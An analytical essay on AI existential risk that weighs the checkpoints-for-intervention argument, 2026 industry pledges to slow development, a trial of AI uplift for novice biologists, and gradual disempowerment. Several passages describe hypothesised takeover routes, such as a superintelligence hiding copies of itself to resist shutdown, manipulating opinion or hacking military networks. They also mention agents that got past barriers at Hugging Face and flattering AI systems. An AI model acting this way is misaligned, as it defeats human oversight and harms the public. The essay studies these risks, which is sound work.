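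Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers defended the idea more fully in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in 2023. They grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, and say that one species can drive another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. They argue that none of these applies to AI at present. People supply AI with its energy, chips and networks, so the two are not competitors. AI can't hunt anyone unless people give it weapons, and its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people decide to build.

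Richards and colleagues also argue that an AI might find people superfluous only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and construction all ran without human workers. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, they say, so full automation is a long way off, and people could intervene at every major step towards it. Until then, a superintelligence should want to preserve humanity because it would need us as much as we need oxygen-producing plants. They accept that extinction by AI is possible, but claim that we would see it becoming more likely in time to act.

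This is a strong argument against an early massacre, and it fits RAND's finding that an AI would have to survive without maintainers, but it is much weaker against disempowerment. Farmers depend on their cattle and take great care to keep them alive, but the cattle have no say in how the farm is run. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to protect them and to make sure they kept working.

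One of the essay's examples also counts against it. To show that superior intelligence does not decide these contests, the essay cites the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, which probably changed the atmosphere and so helped to kill three-quarters of all species, including many more intelligent than a plant. The example does refute the idea of a natural hierarchy in which the clever eliminate the stupid. But it is also a mass extinction without hostile intent, a kind of disaster that RAND's list of requirements leaves out.

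The paper anticipates the reply that an AI could manipulate people into building what it needs. It recommends treating this like phishing, with public education and better software to detect deception. These measures would help against trickery, but an AI might not need to trick anyone, because companies build data centres and automate factories for profit. As the paper says, the steps towards an automated economy are visible. But thousands of owners take them separately, and each owner who refuses loses money to one who doesn't.

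### The numbered argument and the reply to it

Swoboda and colleagues turn this line of thought into what they call the checkpoints for intervention argument. They number its premises as follows:

1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, its development would have to pass through several distinct checkpoints.
2. These checkpoints include:
   - (a) building a superintelligent AI, or not building it
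   - (b) giving up control over the resources it needs to exist and function
   - (c) developing a fully automated economy
   - (d) giving it access to weapons of mass destruction or biological warfare
   - (e) shutting it down if it begins to pose a threat.
3. At any checkpoint, people have the opportunity to intervene and so prevent or reduce the risk.

The argument's conclusion is that people can prevent existential threats from superintelligent AI by making the right decisions. Even if every premise is true, this shows only that people could make those decisions. Anyone who uses the argument to show that the risk is small also has to claim that people probably will. Not building a superintelligent AI is good advice, but it would settle the matter only if someone could get every laboratory to follow it.

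Swoboda and colleagues reply that checkpoint (a) comes before superintelligence exists and the other four come after it, and they have little hope for those four. They argue that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, so it would not depend on people for resources. It could influence public opinion with persuasive messages and fake identities, and break into military networks without being granted access. It would also foresee attempts to switch it off, and could hide copies of itself in many places or become so entangled with power grids and banks that a shutdown would do enormous damage.

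This part of the reply assumes much of what is in dispute. Swoboda and colleagues infer from the definition of superintelligence that such a system would succeed at nearly anything it tried. But a system can be far better than people at a task and still fail at it. Even the best hacker can't break into a machine that has no connection to the outside, and even the best investor can't buy a chip industry that runs itself if none exists. Success depends on how hard the task is and what the defenders have, which may include powerful AI of their own. Richards and colleagues granted that the system would be superintelligent but denied that intelligence alone could replace mines, factories and workers. Swoboda and colleagues don't explain how it could.

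Some of the abilities described in the reply are less far-fetched. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were well short of superintelligence, yet they got past barriers that their developer had meant to hold. According to the Existential Risk Observatory, the RAND report treats deceiving officials who control nuclear weapons and breaking into nuclear systems as serious risks, although not as routes to extinction. Shutting down an AI can also become very harmful without any scheming by the AI, because hospitals and banks rely on it. The reply therefore considerably weakens checkpoint (e), the off switch, but has much less effect on (b) and (c), which concern physical industry.

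The division into "before" and "after" also leaves out the time in between, when AI systems can do serious harm but people can still defeat them. Carlsmith's hopes rest partly on warning shots during that period. If people recognise the danger then and agree on what to do, they may never have to outwit a superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues are pessimistic about both conditions. They write that new abilities have often surprised the developers of AI models, and that tools for explaining what happens inside a model can produce plausible but misleading answers. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down the risk. Their main evidence is the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause. No laboratory joined it. They argue that if companies could not agree to stop while AI still earned them little, there is no good reason to expect them to agree when far more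 is at stake.

### Recognising the danger

The behaviour of the laboratories in 2023 is ambiguous evidence. They may have ignored a real danger for the sake of money, or they may have judged correctly that the models of the time were not dangerous. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives the second explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei is not a neutral judge, since his own company kept going, but his explanation can be tested. If it is right, the companies should have become more willing to slow down as the evidence of danger grew.

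Anthropic called in June 2026 for developers to slow or suspend their work, and in late July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026).

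Amodei published his essay on September 12, three days after a researcher publicly resigned from his company. He said he had changed his mind because of how quickly AI was now helping to build its successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might take over much of the internet by infecting large numbers of computers. This timeline is a worry rather than a worked-out forecast, but if such a takeover happened, no single company could end it by switching off its own machines.

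*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They did not all mean the same thing. Altman agreed outright. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that "the direction is correct" but that details needed working through, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that in July Hassabis had proposed a standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

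Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This concession is limited, because withholding a model reduces misuse by customers but does not stop an intelligence explosion, which would begin with models that companies use internally.

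Swoboda and colleagues' prediction was too gloomy in one respect. Rival executives came closer to agreement instead of moving further apart, even though far more money was at stake than in 2023. They recognised a danger from systems that people could still control, because those systems had misbehaved in plain view. A model that behaved well until it was strong enough to overpower people would give no such warning.

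### What the promises require

Amodei's essay proposes three steps. Companies would let in outside evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and finally governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic only to the first step and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The second step may need legal support, since antitrust authorities could object if competitors agreed to slow down.

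Governments were less willing. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. At the end of September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its terms cover controls and audits but do not limit the pace of development, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

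Discussion of limits on capability began in November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on levels they would not pass until they could better understand and monitor their systems. The levels would be based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Pachocki did not specify what developers would have to achieve before passing the first limit, or who would check, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out.

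On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Amodei published a second essay the same day. The table lists what each statement from that autumn commits anyone to do.

| 2026 | Statement | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Amodei's first essay | Anthropic will give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have |
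| September 12 | Altman's reply | OpenAI will do the same |
| September 29 | White House accord | Six companies will monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, put a board committee in charge of oversight, and meet regularly to set standards |
| November 30 | OpenAI's statement | OpenAI will publish its perplexity figures, and would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control |
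| November 30 | Amodei's second essay | Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely |

None of these legally obliges a company to slow down. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, although Trump called it "morally binding". Several executives who attended the ceremony, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, did not sign. OpenAI's statement does not specify a level for the first limit, who would verify it or a penalty for crossing it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Pachocki admitted, according to the same article, that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its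 models became considerably more dangerous. Amodei still welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability, according to Diario TI.

OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These are real interventions of the kind the checkpoints argument predicts, and the companies gave something up to make them, but the interventions are small. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that pace, even if the company did nothing for six weeks of a year, it would still make about 1.8 years' worth of progress at the old rate.

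AI companies have started to give evaluators the access they promised, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators can't see everything an employee would, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. That much money gives Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic.

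Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but doubts that the company currently winning it should set the pace for everyone. By November, Amodei (2026) was calling for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a controlled pace of progress overall. Public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. If governments passed and enforced such a law, companies could not simply ignore its checks. The law would apply only in countries that adopted it, and Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might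 continue.

Amodei also promises to stop if safety turns out to be impossible, but Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out in time. The objection also applies to OpenAI, which acknowledges in its own statement that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

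## Misuse and gradual loss of control

An AI system that has no aims of its own and does exactly what its users want can still contribute to a catastrophe. A small group might use one to make a weapon that its members could not make without it. Or companies, governments and ordinary people might hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI that they can't take them back.

### Can AI help a novice make a virus?

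Biological weapons get the most attention because a pathogen copies itself, so one success could be enough. Language models now outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, and many researchers fear that amateurs could use them to gain the skills of a virologist. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory with the largest public randomised trial of its kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

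The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the stock list included materials they didn't need.

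The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, although 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. In the chat records, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. This may be why AI did not help more, since beginners may not know enough to spot such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

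This is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The data are therefore compatible with AI giving no help and with it more than doubling the chance of success, but probably not with a tenfold increase.

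Even a modest increase in the chance of success could matter if AI also encouraged more people to try. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and doubled the number of attempts, there would be 2.8 times as many successes on average.

The trial ended in August 2025, so its results aren't conclusive for later models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, because specialised biology models have since reduced errors in sequence analysis and people are getting better at using AI. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a bad suggestion and use a good one. On the other hand, it left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

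### How developers rated their 2026 models

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

The company judges that all its leading models of 2026 fall between the two thresholds, but it has become less sure that they fall below the upper one. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having only CB-1 capabilities. It said the same of Claude Mythos 5, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and in November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in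 *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

The CB-1 ratings may be compatible with the trial's results, though they seem to conflict. The rated models are newer than those in the trial, and a company may treat a model as dangerous only as a precaution. "Meaningfully help" is also a weak standard, which a 1.4-fold improvement might meet.

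CB-2 is the more important threshold for existential risk because, although a known weapon could kill a great many people, a pathogen that threatened all of humanity would probably have to be new. RAND's study suggests that even an engineered pathogen might not reach isolated communities. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found that most of Anthropic's case depends on tests run by people, in which the model failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice. The most recent automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Tests run by people are probably more realistic, but a poor result may partly reflect how skilled the testers were at using the model.

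Developers rely on filters and restricted access to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. Filtering is difficult because a request may not show whether the user intends harm. In September Anthropic reported blocking a request for help with research that would have made the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. The same research could help to develop vaccines. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, also cannot stop others from removing the model's safeguards.

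In computer security, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A cyberattack alone is very unlikely to cause extinction, but it could badly damage an already fragile society.

### Many small harms instead of one disaster

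In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual scenarios "decisive" because an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, destroys humanity or its prospects. She contrasts these with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

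Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to trace the process. It begins with local disturbances, such as a software fault or a false story. These spread to whatever depends on the affected part, and some grow as they spread, for instance when one AI system uses another's mistaken output. Past a threshold, one more small shock abruptly changes the whole system. In an accumulative catastrophe, many separate AI systems each damage a part of society, and each loss makes the others harder to repair, whereas in a decisive catastrophe a single AI system that can reach nearly everything causes the damage.

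Her example is set in 2040. Faked images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and disinformation hampers efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

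Each step is believable, but the last one, from global disorder to permanent collapse, has the least support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 grew from a local outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast harm can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, her scenario is a much stronger reason to raise *p*, the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, than to lower *Q*, the chance that humanity would come through one.

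Another objection is that nobody can predict how so many small effects will combine. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to monitor them, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't help estimate the risk. She acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which signals would show that a society was close to its threshold. Ten years without a collapse would therefore be little evidence for or against her hypothesis.

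### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues describe a route that involves no collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* they argue roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve human interests fairly well.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
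3. As AI replaces that work and thought, institutions lose a reason to serve people, and people lose ways of influencing them.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that no longer need workers, for example, can use their wealth to change the law.
5. People could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to the point where they can't keep themselves alive.

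The second half of step 2 is the most original part. Governments that depend on taxes from wages have a reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated and employed. Rulers who need an army have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd, and harsh laws depend on officials who may enforce them half-heartedly. If AI systems produced the wealth, did the fighting and ran the government offices, these limits on power would disappear even if no legal rights were repealed.

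Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test, because their governments rely less on citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies. Citizens there can be fairly comfortable and still have little say in how the country is run, which fits disempowerment better than poverty would. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a government gets a new source of income, although Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

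One objection is that machines have been replacing human labour for two centuries, during which people in industrial countries gained higher wages and the vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks, so people could move to work that machines couldn't do, whereas AI may be able to do the new work too. This reply depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people at nearly everything, and the tests of 2026 do not yet show that it is.

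### Owners, voters and resistance

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, makes the economic objection. If human wages disappear, people will still own the companies, land and computers, so by default the income will go to them. AI systems might earn money too, but governments could tax it. The essay therefore predicts extreme inequality among people rather than the disempowerment of everyone. Its author guesses that if developers learn to make AI reliably do what people want, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

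Suppose that 60% of a country's income comes from wages and 40% from property. If AI did all the work, all income would come from property, and it could still all go to people. But someone who owned no property would lose their wage and have no income. The objection is therefore a convincing reply to the claim that everyone will lose power, but a much weaker reason to dismiss existential risk. If a few hundred owners and officials controlled everything and no longer needed anyone else, the rest of humanity might have no way to remove them. If that became permanent, it could be an existential catastrophe in the sense that Greaves describes, even though people were still in charge.

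Voters could prevent this by redistributing the income. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, points out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But an election settles who governs only if those who control the money, the police and the army accept the result. At present they depend on a population that can strike or refuse orders, which is a good argument for legislating early. The paper on token taxes, which are taxes on the use of AI, recommends that governments pass one before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

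*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow loss of control would give people years to understand the problem, with capable AI to advise them, so most work on it can wait. Its speed would depend on growth rates. Suppose AI-run activity that benefits nobody makes up 1% of an economy and grows by 10% a year, while the rest grows by 5%. It would take about 99 years to become as large as the rest, or about 22 years if it grew by 30% a year.

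Waiting is also risky because dependence on AI can become hard to undo. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a point at which markets and infrastructure can't run without AI and people have lost the skills to take over. If people only notice the problem then, solving it may be extremely expensive.

The essay also describes how people might fail to act despite good advice. In this scenario, about twenty AI companies compete for customers, many of whom prefer a system that flatters them to one that tells them the truth. Cautious people use less AI and fall behind, while the others adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. The author finds this scenario more convincing than expected. However, it requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for a long time, and the essay suggests this is unlikely because people would probably use AI to fix the misalignment.

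The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both gradual accounts, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit's group, include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out people who resist. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Countries also differ, and the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy may each slow or redirect the spread of AI. A single, worldwide gradual loss of control therefore seems unlikely to him. He expects serious social conflict, perhaps set off by the mere expectation of very powerful AI.

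This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline. But the writers had bargaining power because the studios needed them, and AI would remove that power. The Luddites, whose employers could replace them, had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges. Resistance is therefore most likely to work while people's labour still matters. Differences between countries help only if the slower adopters of AI can stay independent of the faster ones.

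A last objection is that giving up decisions need not be a loss. People who hire an accountant give up control over the bookkeeping but keep control over their money, and may even gain some. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. The comparison seems fair as long as the client can understand the results and dismiss the accountant. Gradual disempowerment becomes existential only when people can no longer understand the results of AI systems or stop using them.

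### Is human folly the real problem?

If these dangers come from careless or malicious people, perhaps the remedy is to deal with the people. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. "Frailty" covers the limits of individuals, such as ignorance, bias and selfishness, and also those of groups and organisations. The roboticist Noel Sharkey expressed part of the idea when he blamed many AI risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". They number the steps as follows:

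1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. People can therefore reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios involving AGI, superintelligence or an AI takeover.

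The argument's conclusion is the second half of step 5.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that the first premise is either false or trivial. Researchers working independently might each publish a harmless result, and those results might be dangerous in combination. If none of the researchers did anything foolish, the premise is false. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is itself a frailty, but then every harm from any technology can be traced back to human frailty, so the premise is trivial and we learn nothing about AI from it.

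Gradual disempowerment is a more realistic example than theirs. A company that replaces its staff because its rivals have done so may be acting sensibly, and so may its customers. If this counts as collective frailty, fixing it requires a change in the law or in incentives, and wiser individuals would not be enough.

The second premise also has a weakness, since people may be unable to overcome their frailties well enough. Swoboda and colleagues note that experts as prominent as Hinton and LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. People might also have no chance to learn from a mistake made with a superintelligence.

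The conclusion doesn't follow even if human error contributes to every AI disaster. Human error contributes to most car crashes, yet engineers have saved many lives by studying crashes and designing seat belts and airbags. Similarly, someone has to study what advanced AI could do to know which human mistakes would be most dangerous. The biology trial did this on a small scale by showing where novices fail and where AI might help them.

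Only the fourth premise and a modest version of the third still stand. Better regulation, more careful companies and less gullible users would reduce many risks from AI, including some existential ones. These changes are worth making even if superintelligence never arrives, but that doesn't show that research on superintelligence is unnecessary.

### Shared ground with present harms

If catastrophe can accumulate, existential risk is hard to separate from present harms. Surveillance, manipulation and job losses harm people now, and they are also the early stages of Kasirzadeh's scenario and of gradual disempowerment. Someone who wants to protect workers this year and someone who fears that humanity will lose its bargaining power by 2050 could support the same tax on AI or the same labour law. Public debate still usually treats existential risk and present harms as separate subjects. Kasirzadeh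 cites a CNN interview in which Hinton said that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on discrimination by AI systems, and that hers were not "existentially serious".

The methods overlap too. Researchers first wanted interpretable models to find out why a system had treated someone unfairly, and they now hope to use related techniques to detect dangerous aims. Kasirzadeh proposes combining the two kinds of oversight. Separate bodies would monitor particular sectors and share what they find, and a central authority would oversee the most advanced systems.

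The agreement has limits. Kasirzadeh does not claim that every present harm could become existential, and an unfair credit decision can be a serious injustice without making civilisation more likely to collapse. Fixing present harms would also do little to stop a system already capable of seizing power. People who expect superintelligence within a few years may think that gradual processes won't have time to matter, and they will still disagree with Gebru about priorities. But they can't assume that work on surveillance or unemployment is irrelevant to humanity's survival. Critics who call talk of existential risk a distraction also have to explain why that applies to scenarios made up largely of the harms they study.

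## What the probability estimates are worth

Published estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, informally called P(doom), run from 0% to nearly 100%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun at 0%, Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano at about 50%, and Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100%. Carlsmith's original 5% and Hubinger's "more than 10%" are moderate by comparison. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for producing these numbers. "Doom" can also mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. Figures also change as people repeat them. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a post in which LeCun put the probability below 1%, a much weaker claim than 0%.

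A list of famous people's guesses is weak evidence of what informed people in general believe. Surveys and forecasting tournaments are meant to measure this by asking many informed people the same question.

### A survey of 2,778 AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The researchers offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working email addresses (15%) replied. Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

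| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from loss of control can't be more likely than one from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Different people answered each question, but the groups were random and too large for chance to be a likely explanation. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

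Wording affected the dates even more. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it did not reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of nearly 70 years.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes an earlier survey in which researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction. In 2023 the median was still 5%. It did not rise between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though the expected date for human-level performance on all tasks moved 13 years earlier. Researchers may have thought about the risk and found no reason to change their estimates, or 5% may be the number people choose for something that seems unlikely but not negligible.

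Critics doubt that the respondents represent the field. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, criticizes the survey for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her invitation, and suspects that the people who do reply are more junior or more eager to be heard. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views on risk, and found no sign of a large bias.

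A rough calculation shows how much such a bias could matter. In the survey, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. If people with that view were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up about 17% of the researchers invited, which is less than half the published share but still a sizeable minority.

### Worries are not probabilities

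A larger and newer survey seems to give a very different result. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main worry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says existential risk did not reach the top ten worries, and presents this as a correction to media hype.

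The two surveys can both be right. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about false information, which is already spreading. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 86% of the respondents who judged a list of future problems considered false information a substantial or extreme concern. The newer survey shows that few researchers worry most about extinction, but it doesn't show how likely they think it is. Its response rate was also only 4%, and its organisers excluded about 20% of the completed answers, according to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, which runs the competing survey that Grace leads.

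An audience at Harvard University gave a mean estimate of 50.5% when asked a question adapted from Grace and colleagues' survey, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to the audience having chosen to attend an event about existential risk. The organisers had also changed the question's wording and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank space for the answer.

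Field tried to find out why experts disagree. He wrote to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, rather than asking for probabilities. Their answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", while those in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own. The groups had some common ground, since 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% of respondents agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

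Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" fairly well or better, and those who did were less likely to call the risks overstated. (The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of the term.) But the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI are more likely to read about it. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship that funded the study, and including them would strengthen the correlation whatever its cause.

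Field's experiment also counts against his explanation. Each respondent read a short text, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and then rated the statements again. Opinions barely changed. One would expect a larger effect if sceptics mainly lacked exposure to the arguments, although a few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind.

### Superforecasters against experts

Knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 therefore brought together 80 experts on various threats and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mainly about politics and economics a year or two ahead. They worked in teams from June to October, wrote down their reasons and could win money for persuading others. Hadshar reports the median forecasts on AI, which came from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI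 experts.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was about eight times as high. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because the true answer could not embarrass them for decades. Even in a later debate organised around the disagreement, the worried side's estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

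The experts were not a typical sample of their profession. In the discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader notes that about 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat. Another notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

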